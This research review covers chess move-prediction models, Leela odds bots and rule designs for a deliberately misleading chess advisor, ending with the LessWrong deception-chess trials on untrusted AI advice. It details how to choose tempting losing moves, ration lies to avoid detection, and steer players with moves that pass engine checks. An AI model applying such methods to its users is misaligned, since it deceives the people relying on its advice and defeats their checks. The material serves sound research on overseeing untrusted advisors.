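*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) first tested the method chess websites had used for years to make an engine play like a weak human, which is to limit its search depth. Stockfish matched the moves of people on Lichess only 33–41% of the time. The deepest version tested, depth 15, was the best match even for fairly weak players, and depth 1 did better than depth 5. A shallow search therefore imitates a weak player poorly. The search depth needed to reveal a group's mistakes may still rise with rating on average, but this helps little in predicting one person's move in a given position.

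Maia uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero but learns from human games. It has nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. Given a position and the previous 12 plies, the network predicts the next human move without searching ahead. Adding search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The versions matched human moves 46% to 52% of the time, compared with at most 46% for Leela, and each did best on players near the ratings it had trained on.

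Maia is better than the engines at predicting large mistakes, but its accuracy falls as the human moves get worse. Good moves are easier to predict because many people find them, while mistakes vary widely. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore trained a separate network to predict only whether the next move will lower the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, it was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had the players' ratings, the clock and the engine's score. For positions that many people had faced, a larger network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of them had blundered. These networks can identify positions where people are likely to blunder, but they don't predict which losing move people will play.

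*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Trained on 169 million games, it matched human moves 53.25% of the time on average, almost two points above the best single Maia. It also gave higher probabilities than Maia to the blunders people actually made. Perhaps more important for an advisor, its predictions change smoothly with rating, whereas the nine separate Maias could predict a good move at one level, a terrible one at the next, and then a good one again. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2 and about 1% for Maia. *Playing Dumb* (2026) keeps the position fixed and varies the rating input to see how the predicted move changes.

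*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Maia-3, which made the largest recent gain in predicting human moves. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position. On a common test set, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for the 2025 model Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Giving the network the seven previous positions also helped substantially.

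All Maia models leave out moves made in time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu (November 2026) account for the clock in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. Their largest model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points over all positions and by 4.92 when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, the lead was only 0.42 points.

Dziwniel and Lu also tested two smaller models, one with the clock and one without, on positions people had faced in severe time trouble. The people blundered in 11.6% of these positions, the model with the clock in 11.4%, and the model without it in 9.5%. When they gave the model with the clock a false reading that showed plenty of time, its rate on the same positions dropped to 9.0%. So an experimenter who gives players little time should not rely on a model that ignores the clock.

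These results seem to conflict with *Otter* (2026), which reports that human-move models systematically predict too few blunders. The results differ because the studies select moves from the network differently. *Otter* takes the most likely move, and the most common human choice in a position is usually sensible even if a fifth of players blunder. Dziwniel and Lu sample moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so rare mistakes appear about as often as they do in human play. Matching the overall blunder rate is easier than predicting which blunder a given player will make, and the probability the network assigns to each losing move is the more useful output for building a misleading advisor.

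Some researchers have tried to model individual players. *Matilda* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to retrain Maia on a single player gained 4 to 5 points but needed at least 5,000 of that player's games. A method from *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from Maia-2, finds similar players in its data, and needs only about 20 games. But in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), retraining Maia-2 on individual players raised average accuracy by only 0.5%. For volunteers in an experiment, a model of their rating group is probably the realistic choice.

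All of these networks learned from people playing without advice, so they can predict at most whether a player might choose a losing move unaided. A player who believes that a strong advisor recommends a move may accept one that nobody at that level would have considered. The networks could therefore underestimate how well some losing moves would work as misleading advice.

### Replies that people overlook

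A losing move is tempting only if the player doesn't see its refutation. Chess coaches often say that people overlook retreats and quiet moves (moves that neither capture nor give check) because they look at forcing moves first. This is plausible, but the large studies described here don't test it, because they sort errors by depth, difficulty, rating and time, not by the kind of reply that punishes them.

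The refutations in both worked examples are quiet moves. Anand's 34...Ne3 came just after a series of captures and checks had ended. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman give a position in which Black is in check and a depth-2 search recommends moving the king to the corner. White replies with a one-square pawn push that traps a rook without capturing anything. A depth-8 search correctly recommends that Black advance a pawn instead. But two examples can't show that quiet refutations are more common or harder to see than others. A fair test would take mistakes with similar losses and depths, and compare how often people make them when the refutation is a capture, a check, a quiet move or a retreat.

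Anderson and colleagues have some statistical evidence on refutations that are hard to find. They counted how many of the opponent's replies to a blunder would fail to punish it. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when most of the replies to the blunders were themselves mistakes. In positions with only one blunder, they blundered less often when most of the replies were mistakes, which Anderson and colleagues left as an open question.

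When few replies punish a losing move, the player is less likely to see the danger, but the misleading advisor has a problem because an opponent of about the same strength is also less likely to find the right reply. Kramnik's capture shows one way around this. Anand's refutation, 34...Ne3, came eleven plies later, after moves that were mostly forced or natural. A refutation at the end of a forcing line gives the opponent several more turns to find it, while the player has to see it before making the first move.

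## Rules for selecting misleading moves with an engine

A selection rule picks the losing move that the misleading advisor should recommend in a given chess position. Every rule described here starts with engine scores for all legal moves. The experimenter converts each score into a win probability, then calculates each move's loss by subtracting its win probability from that of the best move. Simple rules use only these numbers, and more elaborate ones add a shallow search, a model of the player, or a forecast of the opponent's reply.

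### The engine's second choice

The simplest rule is to recommend the engine's second-best move. In most positions, this hardly misleads the player. In the experiment by Le Mercier and colleagues, moves in the tier just below the best lost a median of 32 centipawns, which lowers the win probability in a level game from 50% to about 47%. A language model playing alone in the same experiment lost an average of 31.5 centipawns per move, so an advisor who always recommends the second-best move is hard to distinguish from an honest but slightly inaccurate one. Ten losses of 32 centipawns would lower the win probability in a level game to about 24%, but only if the player would otherwise have found the best move every time.

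Sometimes the second-best move loses a lot because the position has only one good move. That move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the engines and human-move models they compared all matched human moves more often as the gap between the two best moves widened. Choosing the second-best move therefore tends to produce advice that is either nearly harmless or easy to reject. A trial with human players has nevertheless used near-equal moves.

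### A fixed band of loss

An experimenter can control how much harm the advice does by setting a minimum and maximum loss. The engine scores every legal move, and the advisor recommends one at random from those that lose, say, 15 to 30 percentage points. In a level game, this range is about 170 to 380 centipawns. Varying the range shows how the player's trust depends on how bad the misleading moves are.

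The band doesn't account for how a move looks, and in some positions no move falls within it. Le Mercier and colleagues used a related rule with tiers based on rank. They had Stockfish search to depth 18, took its top 20 moves, and drew up to four candidates, which they labelled best, decent, mediocre and worst. The median losses of the three lower tiers were 32, 59 and 514 centipawns, or about 3, 5 and 37 percentage points in a level game. The tiers offer little between 5 and 37 points, the most useful range for misleading moves.

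The liar in that experiment chose a weak move but not the worst one, so that its argument stayed credible. In some turns the researchers assigned the liar a bad move to praise, and it never succeeded. Their default setting therefore assigns it a good move, which it criticizes before steering the group to another. Discrediting the right move seems to work better than promoting the wrong one, at least with language models as players.

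### The move of a weakened engine

Chess programs can also play badly on request, so a weakened engine could supply the bad advice. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* that Stockfish limits its strength by evaluating several candidate moves at shallow depth and adding a random bias that can favour a weaker one. Stockfish maps the requested rating to a skill level between 0 and 19, and picks its move when the search reaches a depth one greater than the level. At level 0, it looks only one ply ahead.

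*Stockfish randomicity*, a thread on a computer chess forum, quotes the code for the bias. In mathematical form, the engine replaces each candidate's score *s*<sub>*i*</sub> with

$$s_i' = s_i + \frac{w\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_i) + \delta\, r_i}{128}$$

and plays the move with the highest result. Here *s*<sub>top</sub> is the best candidate's score and *w* is a weakness setting, which is larger at lower levels. The number *δ* is the gap between the best and worst candidates, capped at one pawn, and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is a random whole number from 0 to *w* − 1, drawn separately for each candidate.

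When *w* is 120, the term with *w* cancels 94% of each move's deficit. A move that gives away a knight (three pawns) then ends up only 0.19 pawns behind the best move, while the random bonus can be as large as 0.93 pawns. If the engine were choosing only between the best move and one that gives away a piece, it would give away a knight about 32% of the time and a queen about 8% of the time. When *w* is 80, it never makes either mistake, but it still plays a move that is one pawn worse about 8% of the time.

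This formula does not account for how tempting a move is. The shallow search makes some natural-looking mistakes because it misses refutations beyond its depth, but even these do not closely resemble human mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared the moves of their Maia networks with those of Stockfish at limited depth and without random bias. Any two Maia versions chose the same move 65% to 79% of the time, but no Maia version agreed with any Stockfish version more than 46% of the time.

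Weakened engines are common opponents. According to *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, another forum thread, the second-weakest computer player on Lichess uses a skill level of −5, a maximum depth of 5 and at most 100 milliseconds per move. Le Mercier and colleagues set their opponent to a rating of 2200. A weakened engine is also poorly suited to giving misleading advice because it often recommends the best move and errs at random moments, so it behaves like a weak honest advisor.

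Stockfish's playing strength is also hard to reproduce. Flick and colleagues gave it 10 milliseconds per move and found that win and draw rates differed between computing set-ups. The strength settings ranked correctly in direct matches but did not form a consistent Elo scale. In later studies, they let the engine search a fixed 3,000 positions per move, so the amount of search did not depend on the computer's speed. An experimenter who adds endgame tablebases should use a recent version of Stockfish. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) records the fix for a bug that could make a strength-limited Stockfish crash or return an illegal move in tablebase endgames.

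### Good when shallow, bad when deep

A rule for finding traps scores each move with a shallow search and a deep one, for example at depths 6 and 24. Among the moves that rank near the top in the shallow search and lose heavily in the deep one, it recommends the move whose score falls furthest. Swing, the measure devised by Biswas and Regan, similarly tracks how a move's score changes over the whole range of depths.

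Research on the opposite kind of move, a good one that looks bad, suggests the best way to measure how misleading a move is. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compose puzzles with counter-intuitive solutions. To recognise such puzzles automatically, they tested several measures on a curated set of positions. The best was the depth at which Stockfish first picks the winning move, with an average precision of 0.74, where 1 would mean that the measure ranked every counter-intuitive position above all the others. The difference between a shallow and a deep score had an average precision of 0.38, and the sum of the differences over all depths, which is close to swing, scored 0.42.

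For a trap, the matching measure would be the depth at which the engine drops the losing move from first place. This may not work as well, because solving a puzzle requires finding a move, while a trap works if the player fails to refute the move the advisor suggests. Feng and colleagues also measured how far search lowers the probability of the move that AlphaZero's network initially ranked first, which applies directly to traps. This measure had a weight of only 0.1 in their combined score, against 1.0 for Stockfish's depth measure.

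The choice of shallow depth matters a good deal. Kramnik's losing capture scored badly before depth 9, so comparing depth 6 with depth 24 would have missed it, while comparing depth 12 with depth 24 would have found it. Traps also tend to have refutations that an opponent of the player's own strength will miss. Nobody appears to have used this rule to choose a lying advisor's moves, although it needs only standard engine settings.

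### The losing move this player would choose

A human-move model can estimate directly which mistakes will look natural to the player. The rule works as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to each legal move for a player of this rating.
2. An engine removes every move whose loss is below a set limit.
3. The rule recommends the most probable move that remains.

Tang and colleagues designed Maia-2 to work from the current position without the preceding moves. An experimenter can therefore run it on positions that have not yet arisen in the game, which also helps predict the opponent's replies.

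Step 3 returns a losing move whenever one is left, even if the model gives it a probability of only 1%. The rule needs a minimum probability, perhaps 10%, below which the advisor recommends a sound move and waits for a later position.

In *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish, with the choice between their recommendations made at random. Maia recommended captures and checks more often than Leela did, so a rule that uses Maia to select misleading moves will probably favour greedy captures and pointless checks. These moves do tempt people, but a player who notices that the advisor's bad moves are nearly always captures can use that pattern to identify the dishonest advisor.

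This rule also seems to be only a proposal. The models predict play without advice, so an experimenter would have to run a pilot study to check how often players accept these moves when someone recommends them.

### Sound moves that lead to difficult positions

A misleading advisor can also do harm without recommending a bad move. It looks for sound moves, say those that lose no more than three percentage points, and recommends the one after which the player is most likely to go wrong. For each sound move *a*, the rule computes the player's expected loss on the following turn:

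$$T(a) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid a) \sum_{m} P(m \mid a, r)\;\text{loss}(m)$$

Here *r* ranges over the opponent's replies and *m* over the player's next moves. The probabilities come from a human-move model and the losses from an engine. If there are five sound moves and five likely replies to each, the engine has to score every move in 25 positions.

The closest test of this idea is in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), which played chess between teams of one strong and one weak program. Before every move, a coin toss decided which program would play, and the two could not consult each other. The weak programs were versions of Maia trained on games by players rated about 1100. One of the strong programs looked two plies ahead, used Maia to simulate the weak players, and chose the move with the best expected result over the possible coin tosses. Its team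 scored 66.5% against a team with Leela as its strong program, although it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

The program's own moves lost 0.21 percentage points more on average than Leela's, but they made the opposing weak player lose an extra 1.38 points on the next move. The weak players in these games lost between 3.4 and 4.2 points per move.

That program was tricking an opponent who moved immediately afterwards. A misleading advisor has to trick the player it advises, who does not move again until the opponent has replied. Hamade and colleagues measured a helpful effect over the same distance. The program lowered its weak teammate's loss two plies later by 0.61 points when the opposing weak program had moved in between, and by 1.88 points when Leela had. An advisor could plausibly raise the loss by similar amounts, but the experiment did not test this, and all the players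 were programs.

Steering can fail when the model of the player is wrong. Programs designed to work with the 1100-rated Maia did not always do well with the 1900-rated one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that the programs played weaker moves to set up exploits that the better player did not fall for. The look-ahead program's median score was only 53.3% when it was tested with models of 23 individual players and used the generic Maia nearest in rating to predict their moves. Programs trained alongside either Maia or a weakened Stockfish of the same strength lost when they were paired with the other.

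An effect of one or two points per move is also small, though the advisor could add to it by recommending a tempting error once the player reaches the difficult position. The main advantage of steering is that a player who later checks each recommendation with an engine finds nothing wrong with it.

### Filters

Whichever rule supplies the candidates, the experimenter should discard moves that lose too little to matter. A reasonable minimum is a loss of 10 percentage points in win probability, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used to define a blunder. By Lichess's formula, this is about 110 centipawns in a level game, but about 220 when the player is already 600 centipawns ahead.

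The loss also has to be real, because a shallow search can report a large advantage that a deeper search does not confirm. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) used Stockfish to score all 960 shuffled starting positions of Chess960, a chess variant, at several depths. At depth 10, the highest score was a 5.89-pawn advantage for White. At depth 30, the highest score was 0.81, and that position's score fell to about 0.5 at depth 40. None of the three highest-scoring positions at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20.

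The score of a losing middlegame move may settle sooner than that of a quiet starting position, because the move often has a concrete refutation. Even so, the experimenter should require a loss of at least 10 points both at two large depths, such as 24 and 32, and in the analysis of a second engine such as Leela.

The refutation should not be visible within a move or two. A search to depth 2 or 3 catches the crudest cases, such as a queen left where the opponent can take it, but a player might find others by moving the pieces through a few natural continuations. Ramanujan and colleagues found that quick games played on from a position by two programs, each searching two plies, often revealed dangers that otherwise took a search of about eight plies to see. An experimenter can run such games after each candidate move and discard the move if the player's side usually collapses.

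Finally, the opponent in the experiment must be able to punish the move. If the opponent is a program, the experimenter can have it play on many times from the position after the bad move and count how often it keeps most of its advantage. These games should run on the same computer and with the same search limits as the experiment. If the opponent is a person, the experimenter can use Maia-2 to estimate the probability of each reply at that person's rating, then add up the probabilities of the replies that punish the mistake.

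Counting the replies that punish a bad move is an easier way to judge how misleading it is than running the practice games. Feng and colleagues accept a puzzle as having a single solution if the best move's winning chances exceed the second-best move's by at least 0.5, while Lichess requires 0.7. The same test, applied to the opponent's options after the bad move, shows whether only one reply punishes it. But a single punishing reply can still be easy to find, for example when it is a simple recapture, so the test should not replace the practice games.

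### Expected harm

The filters give a yes or no answer for each move, and several moves may pass. One way to choose between them is to multiply a move's loss by the chance that the player accepts it and the chance that the opponent punishes it:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{loss} \times P(\text{accept}) \times P(\text{punish})$$

The whole procedure then looks like this:

```
for each legal move m:
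    loss = W(best move) - W(m)            # deep search
    if loss < 0.10:                       skip m
    if a deeper search or a second
       engine gives a loss below 0.10:    skip m
    if a depth-3 search shows the loss:   skip m
    accept = estimated chance that the player plays m if advised to
    punish = share of practice games in which the opponent
             exploits m
    if punish < 0.25:                     skip m
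    harm = loss * accept * punish

if any move is left: recommend the one with the greatest harm
otherwise:           recommend the best move
```

In an example with invented numbers, the best move has a win probability of 0.60, and the advisor is considering four alternatives.

| Move | Win probability | Loss | Accepted | Punished | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.022 |
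| Crude blunder | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.028 |
| Trap | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.080 |
| Human-likely error | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.135 |

The crude blunder loses the most, but hardly anyone would accept it, so it does about as little harm as the second-best move. The human-likely error does the most harm. Against an opponent who always punishes mistakes, however, the trap would do more harm, at 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 compared with 0.15 for the human-likely error. With the other figures unchanged, the trap does more harm than the human-likely error once the opponent punishes the trap more than about 68% of the time. An experimenter who replaces a human opponent with a full-strength engine may therefore need a different selection rule.

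The formula assumes that a mistake does no harm if the opponent fails to punish it immediately. In a real game, the opponent may get another chance a move later, or the player may end up better off than before. The formula also counts some of the opponent's errors twice, because Lichess's curve comes from games between people. A win probability of 0.20 already allows for opponents who sometimes fail to win from a winning position.

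A more serious problem is that the player might have made the same mistake without any advice. Suppose that without advice the player would choose the human-likely error 40% of the time and the trap 10% of the time. The advice adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of the human-likely error but 40 to the chance of the trap. The harm due to the advice is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the human-likely error and 0.40 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 for the trap, which reverses the ranking. Choosing the mistake the player is most likely to make can therefore produce many lost games without showing that the advisor caused them. If players commit to a move before hearing the advice, as Miller and colleagues suggested, the experimenter can directly measure how much the advice changes their choices.

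The formula also scores one move at a time, although a misleading advisor can tell only a few lies per game without being caught. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) studied the honest version of this problem, in which a strong engine may help a weaker one on a limited number of moves. One intervention raised the weaker engine's average score from 0.51 to 0.66 when fixed thresholds determined its timing, and to 0.71 when a calculation weighed the gain from helping now against the value of saving the intervention for later. Two interventions raised the score to 0.822.

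A lying advisor that expects to get away with one lie should recommend the best available losing move only when the harm is greater than the harm it could expect to cause by waiting. The experimenter can estimate the value of waiting by running the move-selection procedure on recorded games between players of similar strength and noting how often a better opportunity comes up later.

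## Engines that play for human mistakes

The selection rules have almost no record of play against people, but a related kind of program has a long one. Since late 2023, volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project have run bots on Lichess that start each game with a piece missing, a handicap called odds. A bot that starts without its queen can win only if the person makes mistakes, and its developers have worked on making those mistakes more likely. Because the bots are opponents that nobody has to trust, their record shows how well a program can steer people into errors, but not how well it can persuade them.

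### Contempt

The first bots relied on a setting called contempt. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position, and contempt adjusts these estimates for a rating difference that the user enters, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). With a large difference, the engine avoids even exchanges and keeps the position complicated, because a weaker opponent is more likely to go wrong there. The knight-odds bot in Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* was set up for a person rated 2800 and a Leela rated 3300. Its developers expected it to perform at about 2600 in games with five minutes per player plus three seconds per move.

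Contempt worked less well at larger handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the bot's play got worse as more pieces came off the board, especially bishops. The network seemed to evaluate positions as if the missing bishop were still there, probably because it had learned from ordinary games.

### Training against imitations of people

The developers then trained networks specifically for odds play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes one trained on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine imitating strong human players. It beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at 15+10, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Komodo Dragon, another strong engine, had scored only 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

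Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the bots and runs them on home computers, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the human-like opponents were at first Maia and similar networks, and that the group later trained some of its own. Each odds network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, which was manageable because training started from a strong existing network.

Another developer, Kolby McGowan, explains in the same thread why the two sides never swap colours during training. The network trains on odds play from one side and human play from the other, so it learns to predict human replies to its own strong moves. Its search can then look for positions where a person is likely to miss the right reply.

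Two knight-odds matches suggest how much this training helped. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat Leela, which was using contempt alone, with six wins, two draws and two losses. In December, Leela with a specialised network beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. In the games at 3+2, Leela scored 1.5 points out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The samples are small, and other changes to the bot may have contributed.

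### Why more search can hurt

Beyond a certain point, the odds bots got worse as they searched more, even though more search should make a bot better at tricking people. Leela's search favours promising lines and averages their results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Leela is losing and has two candidate moves. A quiet move has an expected score of 0.3. A trick scores 0.8 if the opponent makes the natural reply and 0.1 if the opponent finds the refutation. If a person would find the refutation one time in five, the trick's expected score against that person is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

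A short search looks mostly at the natural reply, so it also values the trick at about 0.66. As the search continues, it examines the refutation more and more often because that reply is better for the opponent. The average falls towards 0.1, and the engine plays the quiet move instead, even though the person would probably have missed the refutation.

The developers' first remedy was to limit the search, to about 800 positions per move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a better one, which is to freeze the opponent's replies. When the search reaches a position where the opponent is to move, it works normally for the first *N* visits. After that, it picks replies at random, in the proportions it had reached by then:

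$$P(\text{reply } a) = \frac{n_a}{N}$$

Here *n*<sub>*a*</sub> is how many of the first *N* visits went to reply *a*. Leela's own moves still get the full search. In the example, if the natural reply got 80% of the first *N* visits, the trick would keep its value of 0.66 no matter how long the search ran.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent, with these win rates:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
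|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela won less often when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800, although searching more would make it stronger in a normal game. Playing chess well and exploiting mistakes are therefore partly separate skills. Joshi puts the gain against people online at about 150 Elo points.

But freezing the replies too early can lead to bad moves. In one of Joshi's test games, which started with all the pieces on the board, the search froze after only five visits. White could have kept the position level with a rook move but pushed a pawn instead. The network rated the resulting position as level, at 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, when its true value was about −0.82, close to lost. Such a move works only if the opponent misjudges the position in the same way as the network.

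McGowan reports that newer versions divide the search between the two methods, so the ordinary part catches most of these blunders. Even so, the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. One possible fix is to give the imagined human a separate search in each position, without access to what the engine has already found.

### Results against people

The bots had played 1,002,197 games by 6 December 2025, almost 700,000 of them at queen odds (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025). The same post gives Leela's blitz record at rook odds against grandmasters in the world top 50, and the results of a 90+30 tournament in which Leela started without a rook and moved at blitz speed. The other results below come from Kaufman's posts in Blass's thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy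 with Leela* (2025).

| Piece missing | Opponent | Time | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster rated 2473 | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 |
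| Queen | Players rated over 3000 on Lichess at one-minute chess | 1+0 | 338, 50, 58 |

In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a bot that gives up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against the strongest entrants, mostly international masters, so the project raised the time limit from 3+0 to 3+1. Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in blitz, then won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. No one else reached an even score, and the runner-up, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32.

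Whittington objects in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz results prove little, because people easily overlook simple things at that speed. Time clearly matters, since Leela, playing without a rook, performed like a player rated 2909 against the top grandmasters in blitz but only 2321 in the Jerusalem games, where its opponents had 90 minutes. The gap of about 600 points is somewhat larger than the usual estimate of 500 for the difference between human play at the two speeds. Even with the extra time, the Jerusalem players lost 18 of 31 games.

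These losses rarely came from obvious blunders. According to the project, Leela kept the positions so complicated that people eventually overlooked something, and it won through a series of their smaller errors. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had a Lichess accuracy of at least 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. High accuracy is easier for a player who is far ahead, so the losers probably played worse than these numbers suggest. Kaufman says Leela usually does need a fairly obvious blunder to win when it starts without a queen.

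Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position, and choosing strange pawn structures that people have little experience with. Kaufman argues that a side that is behind should avoid equal exchanges against any opponent, not only people, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. So some of the bots' success comes from good odds play in general rather than from knowledge of human weakness.

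The bots' assumptions about their opponents can also be wrong. Leela is configured for a person strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on and often lose. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against the titled players and 2321 overall.

### Advice that allows for later mistakes

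*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to help players. An engine's best move is best only if the player follows it up correctly. A winning attack that needs ten exact moves may be worse for a weak player than a modest move that keeps an extra pawn.

The Valuemax method uses a Leela network trained on 256 million positions from Lichess games by players rated 400 to 2800. For a given rating, the network predicts the next move and the expected result if people of that rating finish the game. Valuemax recommends the move with the highest such expected result, which can differ from Stockfish's choice.

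The researchers first compared the two methods on 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings, with the network playing out the rest of the game for both sides. Valuemax's moves beat Stockfish's by just over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 for players rated 2400. In simulated full games, the researchers gave advice whenever the expected gain exceeded a threshold. Valuemax was better for 800-rated players even when they received advice on half of their moves, but for 2400-rated players only when they received it on at most 5%. Stockfish did better with more frequent advice because the advisor was then also choosing many of the later moves.

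In the human trial, 20 players from local chess clubs played 600 games. Detecting a difference of one or two points would have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers chose 100 positions where they expected Valuemax to gain at least 20 points over both Stockfish's move and typical human play. Each participant played ten games after a human move, ten after Stockfish's and ten after Valuemax's, all at 3+2. Their opponent was the trained network, playing at the level of the position.

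Below a rating of 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than both alternatives, leading by more than 35 points among the weakest players. Among the strongest players, it did no better than Stockfish's move, although the network had predicted a lead of at least 20 points for them too. The network's prediction was also wrong for the weakest players.

These players never received any advice. Each game started with the recommended move already played, so the trial measured what happens when people follow recommendations exactly, not whether they would accept them. The players' opponent was the same network that had picked the Valuemax moves, which may have favoured those moves.

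### The same methods with the opposite aim

No one appears to have built a misleading advisor along these lines, so the rest of this section is inference. The simplest change is to reverse Valuemax. Among the moves that an engine considers sound, the advisor recommends the one with the worst expected result for a player of this rating:

$$a^{-} = \arg\min_{a}\; V_H(a) \quad \text{where} \quad W(\text{best}) - W(a) \le 0.03$$

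*V*<sub>*H*</sub>(*a*) is the expected result if people finish the game after move *a*, and *W* is the engine's win probability. The steering rule described earlier accounts only for the player's next mistake, whereas *V*<sub>*H*</sub> covers the rest of the game. Players would probably accept these moves more readily than outright blunders.

The harm would usually be small. In random positions, even the gap between Valuemax and Stockfish's best move was at most a couple of points. But the researchers found positions with much larger gaps, and an advisor consulted on dozens of moves can wait for one. In such a position, it could even recommend Stockfish's first choice, which a weak player may not be able to follow up. However, the trial compared this move with better advice and did not establish that it would leave the player worse off than no advice.

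An honest advisor that always recommends the engine's best move could do the same harm by accident. An experimenter who compares honest and misleading advisors should therefore design the honest one to account for the player's later mistakes, at least for weak players who hear advice only occasionally. Otherwise, the comparison will understate how much a good advisor can help.

Search-contempt would also need a change. Joshi freezes only the opponent's replies, because Leela plays its own moves. An advisor plays neither side, so its search would have to use human-like moves for both the player and the opponent. A full search of the player's side would evaluate positions as if the player found every way out of trouble, and would reject the same tricks as an ordinary search.

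An advisor could probably achieve less than the odds bots do. A bot chooses its own moves and can play a strange knight retreat without justifying it, whereas an advisor has to get the player to accept each move. If a bot's trick fails, it can try another on the next turn, but a player who catches an advisor lying may ignore its advice from then on.

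## Trials in which human players were advised by liars

In late 2023, a few volunteers on the forum LessWrong ran trials in which human liars tried to persuade a player to make a bad move, something the odds bots never have to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, suggested on Facebook that chess could help show whether people can hand AI safety research to systems they don't trust. An amateur would get advice from three experts, two of them lying, and the experimenter would see whether the amateur's play improved. A forum member called Zane asked for volunteers to try the idea on 25 October 2023 and reported the first game nine days later, according to *Chess*, the forum's index of posts on the game.

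Zane wanted an opponent who would nearly always beat the player and nearly always lose to the advisors, so that a win would have to come from good advice. The advisors could not use engines, because Zane wanted them to explain (or lie about) their own reasoning. Aphyer, a volunteer who later became one of the liars, pointed out that a player with enough time could have two advisors who disagreed play out the position against each other. Zane preferred a time limit too short for that, because people can't try out an AI's plan on a copy of the world before acting on it.

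### The first game

An outsider assigned Zane to be the honest advisor and Aphyer and Adam to be the liars, and told each of them in private. In *Deception Chess*, Zane very roughly estimates that Alex, the player, had a strength of 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale and the advisors up to 1500–1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a Chess.com program nominally rated 1600, though Zane thought its real strength was 1200–1300. At the midpoints of these ranges, Alex would score about 9% against Komodo without help, and an advisor about 85%. Nobody played practice games to check these estimates.

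The game took about two and a half of the three hours allowed. The four people talked on a chat server, where Alex posted a screenshot after each move. Komodo replied to each move within seconds. Both liars knew the opening better than Zane did, and they gave good advice at first to avoid suspicion.

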